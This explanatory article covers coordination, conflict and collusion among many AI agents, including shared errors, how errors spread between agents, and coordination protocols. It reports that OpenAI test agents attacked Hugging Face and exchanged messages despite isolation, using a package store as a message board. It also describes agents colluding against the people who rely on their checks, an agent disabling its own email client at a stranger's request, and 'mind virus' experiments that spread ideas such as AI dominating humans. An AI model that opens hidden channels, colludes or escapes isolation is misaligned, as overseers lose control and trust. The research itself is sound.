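# Coordination and Conflict Among Many Independent AI Systems

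## What links many AI systems and what keeps them apart

Research on coordination and conflict among AI systems covers cases where many systems act at once, for different people, and affect one another's results. Part of it comes from computer science, where engineers have for decades built teams of programs that share a goal. Much of the rest comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

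A *model* is a trained neural network that turns an input into an output. In practice, it is a very large file of numbers called weights. An *agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, to pursue a task over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* uses the word similarly, for language models that take multi-step actions on behalf of users. An agent's *principal* is the user, company or group it acts for. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single expensive training run can supply millions of instances, because copying a file costs almost nothing. Most of the vocabulary for the ways groups of agents go wrong comes from that survey.

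When the survey came out in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's accompanying notice, *New Report*, described groups of AI agents as still relatively rare. By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to the company's own count, reported for Reuters by Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That month, interactive agents at Anthropic ran for six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). These figures come from one unusual firm. Looking at the wider world, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents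 on today's most capable models, counting each continuously running session as one agent. This is an estimate of capacity rather than use, and Li and Bye leave open whether there will be work for that many.

The number of AI systems does not show how many separate judgements are involved. Thirty thousand copies of one model may be more like one adviser consulted thirty thousand times than a town of thirty thousand people.

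### Four kinds of link

Two agents are *independent* when knowing the errors or choices of one doesn't help you predict those of the other. Separate machines and separate owners don't guarantee independence, because agents can still be linked in at least four ways.

AI systems may have a common origin, with either the same weights or different weights trained on overlapping data. Two instances of one model tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs even without any contact, so separate systems can make the same mistake around the same time.

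AI systems may have a *channel*, meaning any way for one agent's action to inform another. A channel can be a messaging system, a file that both agents can open, or a comment that one leaves in a program and the other later reads. It doesn't have to be built for that purpose. The OpenAI test agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages although they were supposedly isolated.

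AI systems may share an environment, such as a code base, a market or a server. One agent's actions then change the conditions in which another works, even if neither knows the other exists. For example, an agent that fills a disk can stop other programs on that machine. Shared environments also often become communication channels, since an agent that can see traces of another's work can learn from them.

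Finally, their rewards may be linked, meaning that one agent's actions affect how well the other does by its own measure of success. The rewards can rise and fall together, as on a team, or conflict, as at an auction, but usually they do some of both.

Two second-hand camera dealers, Ana and Ben, might compete for the same customers and each use a shopping assistant to buy stock on the same auction site. The two assistants happen to run on the same model. They would look entirely separate on an organisation chart, because they have different principals, accounts and instructions and cannot message each other.

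A misleading listing that fools Ana's assistant will probably fool Ben's too, because both run on the same weights. When Ana's assistant buys the last good lens, Ben's has fewer lenses to choose from. The site displays bids, which gives the assistants a channel, since each bid from Ana's assistant reveals something about what she is willing to pay. The assistants' rewards conflict when both want the same camera, but both dealers gain if prices on the site stay low.

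Cutting one link leaves the others in place. If the site hid the bids, that channel would close, but the assistants would still misread the same listings. If Ben switched to another company's model, the shared misreadings should become rarer, but the competition for lenses would continue as before. Whether Ana's and Ben's assistants are independent therefore depends on the particular error or choice.

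The example also shows why matching behaviour is poor evidence that agents have communicated. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can become correlated only if information reaches them, but that information may come from a common cause rather than from each other. If both assistants start bidding in steps of exactly seven euros, they may have picked up the habit from each other's bids, or both may have had it since training.

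### A coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory describes linked rewards exactly. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a *payoff* for each player in each outcome, which is a number representing how good the outcome is by that player's own goals. A *best reply* is an option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A combination of options is a *Nash equilibrium* when every player's option is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own option.

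Suppose two self-driving cars, A and B, meet on a narrow road with no markings. Each cell of the table below lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *coordination game*. A's best reply is to keep left if B keeps left, and right if B keeps right. The game has two equilibria in which the cars pass safely, and the payoffs favour neither. Two flawless reasoners using only this table could still crash, so they need something from outside it, such as a traffic law, a signal, or a common habit.

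Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on this problem. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each fine-tuned model followed its own rule, and the two rules were incompatible. This mechanism should carry over to real traffic, but the failure rates won't, because the models are old and forty runs are few.

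A different example illustrates the other basic game. Ana's and Ben's assistants both check the auction site for new listings, and each can check sparingly or constantly. An assistant that checks constantly finds bargains first, but if both do, the server becomes very slow.

| | Ben's checks sparingly | Ben's checks constantly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's checks sparingly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana's checks constantly** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

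If Ben's assistant is sparing, Ana's gets 5 from constant checking and only 3 from restraint. If Ben's checks constantly, Ana's gets 1 from doing the same and 0 from restraint. Constant checking is therefore the best choice for Ana's assistant whatever Ben's does, and the same holds for Ben's. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each gets 1, although both would prefer the top left, where each gets 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. They call the restrained option "cooperate" and the other "defect". Better reasoning doesn't help the assistants the way a signal helps the two cars, because both can understand the table perfectly and still end up with 1 each.

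### What repetition and likeness change

The argument so far assumes that the game happens once. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one, and that each assistant follows a simple rule: check sparingly until the other one checks constantly, then check constantly for ever after. An assistant that sticks to the rule earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of $3/(1-\delta)$. One that breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, which comes to $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Restraint pays at least as well when

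$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Restraint becomes an equilibrium when two assistants have at least an even chance of meeting again, subject to two easily overlooked conditions. First, each assistant must be able to find out what the other did, which requires some channel of information. Second, neither can know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round because defecting could not affect later ones. Expecting this, they would also defect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

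Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language models managed a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution over many rounds. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Retaliation may be part of the explanation. Earlier work on such dilemmas found that when one agent takes too much, the others respond by taking more themselves, so the threat that was supposed to restrain everyone speeds up the resource's depletion.

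Common origin can also weaken the case for defection, which treats the other player's choice as fixed regardless of one's own. If Ben's assistant is nearly a copy of Ana's, then Ana's assistant has some reason to expect that Ben's will make the same choice it does. Let $p$ be the probability that the two choices match. Restraint has an expected payoff of $3p$, and constant checking has one of $p + 5(1-p)$. Restraint is better when $p$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, even in a game played once.

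The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this line of thought superrationality, and evidential decision theory endorses it. Critics answer that Ana's assistant cannot *cause* Ben's to do anything, and that constant checking gives a better result whatever Ben's does. Philosophers have not settled the matter. For rival shopping assistants, $p$ also may not be anywhere near 71%. The two share weights, but they have different instructions and histories, and either difference could be enough to make them choose differently.

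### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the ways groups of agents fail into three types, based on whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In the driving table, it is either of the cells with two zeros. Agents share a goal in this sense if they win or lose together, as teammates do, so two agents that each want the same prize for themselves do not qualify. Humans rarely share a goal this fully, because they nearly always have some private interest as well. AI agents often do, because one principal can give the same objective to any number of instances.

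The survey uses *conflict* to mean a failure to cooperate among agents whose interests partly clash and partly overlap. An outcome counts as such a failure if it could be better for one agent without being worse for another. Mutual defection fits, since moving from payoffs of 1, 1 to 3, 3 would help both agents. Hostility is not necessary, so an overfished lake or a server overloaded by two shopping assistants counts as well as a war. If the agents' interests are wholly opposed, every gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so they have no joint benefit to miss and the survey does not count the outcome as a failure of cooperation.

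*Collusion* is cooperation that people did not want. The prisoner's dilemma describes it with every number unchanged if "checks sparingly" is relabeled "bids low" and "checks constantly" is relabeled "bids high". The assistants again do best together in the top left cell, but now the people selling cameras receive less money, and the table doesn't include their payoffs. The same cooperation that resolved the conflict on the server is collusion in the auction. When the game is repeated, a $\delta$ of one half or more will keep bids low, just as it protects the server.

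Distinguishing collusion from welcome cooperation requires knowing more than the agents' payoffs. It also depends on who else is harmed and what the principals or the law intended. Collusion can arise even in a pure coordination game, where the agents have no conflict of interest. For example, if one agent writes code, another approves it, and both do best when the code passes, their cooperation can harm the person who relied on the check.

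According to the survey, miscoordination will tend to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, while conflict and collusion could get worse because they stem from the agents' goals. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as something that technical standards can reduce. It makes the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably drift into conflict and collusion whenever these benefit them, regardless of safety training. That conclusion seems premature. It follows if agents maximise a fixed measure of their own gain, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models do this.

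Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors behind the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack), and multi-agent security. They don't claim that the list is complete or that its items are mutually exclusive. They include common origin under network effects, as "homogeneity and correlated failures". They also allow for harm that has little to do with anyone's goals, where agents are incompetent or easy to attack. For example, if two assistants fall for the same fake listing, both dealers lose their money even though the assistants have not miscoordinated, fought or colluded.

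## Why separate AI systems can fail together

Separate AI systems can fail together in two ways. In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail at once because they share a source, such as a model or its training data. For example, Ana's and Ben's shopping assistants might both fall for the same fake listing because of a shared source. In *spread*, an error passes from agent to agent through a channel. Ben's assistant might see a bid from Ana's and take it as evidence that the listing is genuine.

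### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose a software company has three AI reviewers check every program before release, and each misses 10% of the faults. A fault reaches customers only if all three miss it. If the reviewers miss faults independently of one another, that happens to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the faults, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. The blind spot covers 5% of all faults, and no reviewer ever catches these. Among the other 95%, each reviewer independently misses about 5.3%, which brings its total back to 10%. The share of faults that all three miss is then

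$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501.$$

So about 5% of faults get through instead of 0.1%. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this, because each still misses 10%. Adding reviewers doesn't help much. Ten reviewers with the shared blind spot would still miss 5% of faults, while ten independent reviewers would miss one in ten billion.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the same model for any number of systems $m$:

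$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,m}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of cases on which every system fails, $\pi$ is the share on which they all fail for a common reason, and $\alpha_0$ is each system's failure rate on the remaining cases. As $m$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and $\beta$ approaches $\pi$.

Most studies compare models two at a time instead of measuring $\beta$. In the example, any two reviewers both miss about 5.3% of the faults. The share that all three miss could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 5.3%, depending on whether the pairs miss the same faults or different ones. Chen proves that pairwise results leave the same uncertainty for any group of three or more. Comparing pairs can therefore show that models aren't independent, but not how often a large group will all fail at once.

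### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of pairs of models. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so agreement on correct answers doesn't count. For 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, errors matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

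Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

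Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by luck alone, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

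where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement they observe and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means that two models are no more alike than independent ones. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option rather than only its top choice. By this measure too, the mistakes of more capable models were more similar. (Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour models like themselves, a matter for the section on AI systems that test one another.)

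Some of this agreement has causes other than a shared defect. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that accurate models may prefer them. Similarly, two good students who both get a question wrong will often choose the same nearly correct answer. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 analysis of a test with over 12,000 questions, found 160 questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong. It traces some of the strongest agreement to flaws in the test.

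Chen measured how often whole groups of models fail together, not just pairs. He gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%, and it underestimated by more as the group grew, which is what a shared blind spot would produce. The finding needs some caution because it comes from a one-author company preprint, and with only 17 such problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

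Agents mostly do open-ended work, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a large group of them would fail together. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and asked for free answers, every model failed the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. A panel of five language models graded the free answers, so shared grading mistakes may have added to the count.

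Studies in particular fields also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). At that level, asking all three models would be little better than asking one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

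*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the deviations of eight models rose and fell together across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, compared with 0.74 in the forecasting study. The two studies may have used different model versions, but more likely, two models can be nearly independent on one kind of task and closely correlated on another. An operator who wants independent reviewers would have to measure their errors on the work they will review. Buying from different companies is not enough, because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, companies train on overlapping public text, derive models from common bases and evaluate them on the same tests.

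### When many firms use the same algorithm

Shared errors have further effects when many organisations use AI to make decisions about the same people. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for cases where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that this reliance can leave competing employers worse off, and Kim and colleagues tested predictions from this research.

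A better tool can produce a worse result when several firms adopt it. In an invented example, two firms are looking for the same excellent applicant. Each firm's own screening recognises her 75% of the time, independently of the other's. A new algorithm would recognise her 80% of the time, so either firm would improve its screening by switching. If neither switches, the chance that at least one firm recognises her is about 94%. If both switch, it falls to 80%, because whenever the algorithm overlooks her, both firms do.

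Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions, in which language models ranked the applicants and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and one job description, the same quarter of applicants would get every interview, leaving 75% with none. An applicant whom the models wrongly rate as weak can't overcome the error by applying elsewhere, though some of the people shut out may have suited none of the jobs.

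### What happens with copies of one model

The evidence so far concerns different models. Copies of one model should be more alike, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments with such copies. In one, 30 agents started at the same moment to build a game together. Each could choose any name for its branch (a separate line of work in a shared codebase), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop".

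A name clash is easy to fix, but it shows how similar the agents' choices were when they had almost unlimited options. Agents also made similar choices on larger decisions. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws pictures by simulating light) or a compiler that can translate its own source code. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

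In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which severely reduced their rewards. The previous section gave an argument that near-copies might cooperate because each can expect the other to match its choice. These agents did match each other's choices, but on defection, so similarity makes agents choose alike without ensuring that they choose the better option.

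The most extreme numbers come from a system that could handle only a limited flow of jobs. Agents that had no other way to coordinate started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. The agents' similarity may not be the main cause. In the previous section's server game, constant checking was each assistant's best choice whatever the other did, so different agents could have flooded the queue too. But when the agents are copies, it is less likely that some will hold back.

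These experiments were close to a worst case because the agents shared a model and often a prompt, and in the branch example they also started at the same time. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. The experiments don't show how much less alike agents become when, for example, two copies have worked for different companies for a month. This matters a lot because so many deployed agents run on a few popular models.

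### How an error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a false claim spreads through a team of agents. The claim can spread only through contact, which the paper defines as one agent's output entering another's *context*, the text an agent has available as it works. At each contact, there is some probability that the receiving agent adopts the claim and uses it as a premise.

Multiplying these two quantities gives the *reproduction number*, a term from the study of epidemics. It is the average number of further agents that adopt an error from each agent that already has it:

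$$R = \text{contacts} \times \text{chance of adoption}.$$

If ten agents read each agent's notes, and each reader adopts an error with probability 0.2, then each mistaken agent misleads an average of $R = 10 \times 0.2 = 2$ others. One mistaken agent leads to two more, those lead to four, and the tenth round adds about a thousand. If the operator blocks 60% of the contacts, four readers remain and $R = 4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. Each round is then smaller than the last, and a single error leads to five cases on average, including the original, before it dies out. The threshold between growth and decline is $R = 1$, which the operator reaches here by blocking half the contacts. Making readers more sceptical works equally well, since ten readers with an adoption probability of 0.08 also give $R = 0.8$.

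$R$ is only an average, so chance still matters. Even at $R = 2$, the error in this example has about a 16% chance of dying out by itself, mostly because the first ten readers might all ignore it. If an operator runs one test and nothing spreads, that is only weak evidence that errors won't spread later.

Averages can also hide differences between agents. Suppose one agent in five adopts everything it reads and the other four adopt nothing. The average chance of adoption is still 0.2. But if the gullible agents mostly read one another's notes, $R$ among them is close to 10. If they are scattered so that only resistant agents read their notes, $R$ is close to 0. This is realistic because copies of a model tend to be gullible about the same things.

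The formula also assumes that each contact has the same independent chance of success. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), adoption instead followed an S-shaped curve. Weak social pressure had little effect, but adoption rose steeply once the pressure passed a certain level. Beliefs also spread further in networks where an agent's neighbours are connected to one another. A count of contacts would miss this effect, which depends on several neighbours repeating the same thing. Established beliefs were harder to remove than to prevent, so bringing $R$ back below 1 may come too late.

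Even weak links can add up across a network. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly one agent's preferences shifted another's and found average coefficients between 0.14 and 0.30, in an experiment with only two repetitions. In a chain, where each agent influences only the next, an effect that weak fades. But if seven agents each influence the other six with a coefficient of 0.2, the combined effect on each agent is 1.2, and the shift can sustain itself. For this reason, *Contagion Networks* assesses the whole pattern of links instead of the strongest one.

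Finally, $R$ doesn't measure how often errors start. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the first appearance of a forbidden strategy, its spread to other agents and those agents' recovery as separate processes. An agent may rarely invent a harmful shortcut itself but readily continue one it finds in another agent's plan. Common cause and spread can then reinforce each other. If a thousand copies of a model each make the same mistake independently, and $R$ is a seemingly safe 0.8, a large enough population will still have about 5,000 cases in total, which would look like an epidemic from outside.

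### A two-week test with live agents

Outside simulations, the evidence of spread comes mostly from individual cases. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord to communicate with people and, in some cases, other agents. The agents could run commands without restriction and rewrite any of their files, including their instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them.

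The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches. The eleven case studies include unsafe practices passing from one agent to another and agents sharing libellous claims with each other. Other failures began with people. In one, someone who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and ended up disabling its own email client. An agent that will do this for a stranger could plausibly do the same for another agent, which would allow unsafe behaviour to spread between them.

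*Agents of Chaos* shows that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are. The researchers were looking for failures, and their set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says that its agents are not meant for several users. People also started most of what the agents did. Left alone, the agents rarely took the initiative and tended to ask for instructions, which would slow the spread of failures. However, cheating did spread in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, described in the section on rules and institutions.

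### Open persuasion and hidden associations

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how ideas and goals spread between agents under controlled conditions. The paper defines a *mind virus* as an idea or goal that makes an agent pass it on to others. The researchers used a language model to write candidate ideas, kept those that spread best, had the model vary them, and repeated the process.

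The first test used a team of six coding agents, one of which was instructed to spread an idea. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread in every model tested. Harmful ideas spread less readily. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to convince the rest, even harmless ideas seldom spread through the team.

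A second test imitated a large, loose network. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Agents that saved an idea in a file that the software loads into their instructions at every start passed it on in 55% of later meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an idea tends to spread to a growing number of agents when each agent meets more than $1/p$ others, where $p$ is the chance of passing it on, which is equivalent to $R > 1$. Two meetings per agent would be enough at 55%, and six at 17%.

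However, a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost totally immune, even to new ideas the researchers evolved specifically to get past it. Warned agents often also persuaded the other agent to clean up its files. Giving agents a task also reduced the spread, mainly because busy agents forgot to pass the idea on. In an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the researchers' method failed to produce an idea that spread. They also found no evidence of very successful spread on the real Moltbook, despite several attempts there.

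The ideas often changed as they spread. Some gradually lost their original message but kept spreading just as well. One, for instance, began as a claim about American dominance and became a claim about the importance of Linux servers. Adoption rates alone would not have shown this change.

The artificial conditions bias these results in both directions. The agents were mostly idle, had little else in their context and could edit their own instructions, which made it easier for ideas to spread. But the search for effective ideas was fairly basic, and a skilled attacker might do better. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the other two were in its fellows programme, so independent tests of how well Claude models resist these ideas would be valuable. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited, and add that clearing an idea from a large network could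 require resetting most of the affected agents at once.

A warning works because the reader can recognise what it is being asked to do. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied influence that is much harder to recognise. Language models have accidental associations between unrelated things. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to love the number 613 also makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Weckbecker and colleagues arranged six agents in a chain, each talking to the next, and told one of them to love a number with such an association. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal, and excluded the few conversations that had mentioned the animal associated with the number.

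The preference weakened as it passed down the chain. Compared with random numbers, numbers associated with lions made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name lions, on average, and the sixth agent about twice as likely. In the sixth agent, the effect was still statistically clear for only three of the ten animals. The comparison with random numbers is important because any conversation about loving a number changed the agents' answers, sometimes a lot.

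To see whether this could do harm, Weckbecker and colleagues looked for numbers that made agents more or less likely to repeat common misconceptions. The average difference in accuracy between "truthful" and "deceitful" numbers was 1 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 points in the third. The conversations themselves lowered accuracy more, from about 79% to between 71% and 74%, whichever kind of number the agents discussed. The hidden influence exists, but in this test it was far too weak to turn an agent against its principal.

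The two studies are compatible. The ideas in *Mind Viruses* carried open instructions, which made them strong but easy to refuse. *Thought Virus* used messages that contained nothing obviously worth refusing, but their effect faded with each step. A method that combined the strength of the first with the concealment of the second would be a serious danger, and neither study found one. *Thought Virus* tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, so its results are weak evidence about the agents that companies now deploy. The associations are also specific to each model. A number associated with lions in one model may have no such association in another, so a chain of different models should carry the bias less well.

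### What a mix of models buys and costs

Using different models helps most when harm requires all of them to fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports an experiment in which voting among three agent-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also reports that in another study, the gain from mixing models was less than half of what it would have been if the models failed independently. Chen found a smaller benefit, with a mixed group of three models of similar accuracy doing about 2.7 percentage points better than three answers from the best single model.

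Similar accuracy is essential for a majority vote to help. Chen found that, across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one. The same problem appeared among the 15 models in the Colombian law benchmark. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%.

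In the simulated job market, employers hired the best applicants most reliably when they all used the newest models. These models made similar errors, but were accurate enough to make up for it. Of the arrangements that used language models, having every firm use the same model was the worst for employers. It was the best for applicants who found a job, because the few whom the model favoured got offers from many firms and could choose among them. It also reduced the benefit of applying to more firms. People who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants independently at random.

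Mixing models can also make coordination harder, as with the two driving models in the previous section that had learned opposite rules for making way for an ambulance. It also doesn't always slow the spread of influence. *Contagion Networks* found that influence within one model family was three to five times weaker than an earlier study had found between GPT-4o and DeepSeek. That comparison uses only one pair of different models, but it is a reason to test a mixed group before trusting it.

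Whether identical or independent systems are safer depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of falling for a malicious message. If they are identical, there is a 10% chance that all five fall for it and a 90% chance that none do. If they are independent, the chance that all five do drops to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does rises to 41%. Independence is clearly better for reviewers who check the same program, since one alert reviewer is enough to catch a fault. It can be worse for agents that share a machine because, as Papadopoulos and colleagues note, an attacker who controls one agent may already have access to everything on the machine. A company running such agents would do better to use its most resistant model for all of them and restrict what each copy can reach.

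## How AI agents coordinate

Agents that share a goal still have to decide who does what, when, and in what form. People can decide some of this for them by writing rules or putting one agent in charge. Agents can also work it out among themselves through messages, marks left in a shared workspace, or habits that each expects of the others. The amount of advance design these methods need ranges from a lot to none, and two agents can sometimes make matching choices without any contact.

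### A coordinator that hands out tasks

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for networked computers to share work through something like competitive bidding. A machine with a job to assign becomes that job's manager, and the machine that takes it on becomes the contractor. The roles are temporary, and one machine can manage some jobs while it carries out others.

In Smith's example, a network of machines maps vehicle traffic. Machine 25 has plenty of computing power but no sensors, so it needs readings from machines with sensors.

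1. **Announce.** Machine 25 broadcasts the kind of task, who may bid (machines in its area with a sensor), what a bid must contain (the bidder's position and a list of its sensors), and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each eligible machine ranks the announcements it has received. Machine 42 bids on this one, giving its position and listing three sensors.
3. **Award.** Machine 25 compares the bids and gives machine 42 a contract to supply data from two of the three.
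4. **Report.** Machine 42 sends back its results, in instalments if necessary, and then a final report.

Bidding is useful here because each side has information the other lacks. The manager needs sensors spread across its area, while a sensor machine works best with the nearest manager because communication is easier. A contractor can also split its job and announce the parts, so a hierarchy forms without anyone designing it. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the job again.

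When no machine bids, though, the manager can't tell whether the machines are all busy, are all ineligible, or rank other tasks higher. It should wait if they are busy but loosen its requirements if they are ineligible. Smith therefore let managers demand an immediate reply that gives the reason.

He also included a shortcut, the *directed contract*. A manager that already knows which machine should do a job assigns it directly, and the machine accepts or gives a reason for refusing. Most current systems work more like this than like the full auction. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, gives the pieces to *subagents*, and combines their results. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, has an "ultra" mode in which it starts its own subagents and assigns each a piece, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. Subagents are often instances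 of one model and differ mainly in what they have already read, so there is less reason to ask which is best suited to a job.

Smith thought his protocol was best suited to problems that split into fairly independent subtasks. The same limit applies to orchestrators, and it explains much of the difference between the successes and failures described below.

### Protocols between different owners' agents

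An orchestrator usually works inside one organisation's system. Agents with different owners need a common format for finding and instructing one another. Google created one such standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), in 2025. Agents use it to present what they can do, pass on tasks and follow progress, which is close to what Smith's messages did. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, though this doesn't show how heavily they used it. The article describes a pilot in which agents of the distributor Gordon Food Service and its supplier Tyson Foods exchanged information about products and sales while keeping their internal tools separate.

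Other connections between agents are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Meta previewed a Personal Agent Protocol that would let a person's assistant ask a shop's agent about a return instead of reading the help page. OpenAI would like its personal assistants, called Dots, to talk to one another, but a member of its technical staff said in December that the company was not actively working on this.

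Language models can also do without a special format, because they can write to each other. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents acting for 69 employees bargained over second-hand goods in ordinary chat channels and closed 186 deals. Agents in a later trial with book swaps had trouble understanding an owner's taste well enough to pick a book the owner would like, a problem that comes before any bargaining and that no protocol solves.

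A working connection does not ensure that agents use what they receive. Exame describes a study in which researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere examined more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and identified 14 types of failure. In some of these failures, agents ignored messages from others or kept important information to themselves.

### Traces in a shared environment

Agents can coordinate without addressing one another if each can see what the others have done. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, a word first used for termites, which build where earlier termites have left material. An agent that finds a half-written file in a shared code base can infer that someone is already working on that part. OpenAI's test agents went further and used an internal store of software packages as a message board.

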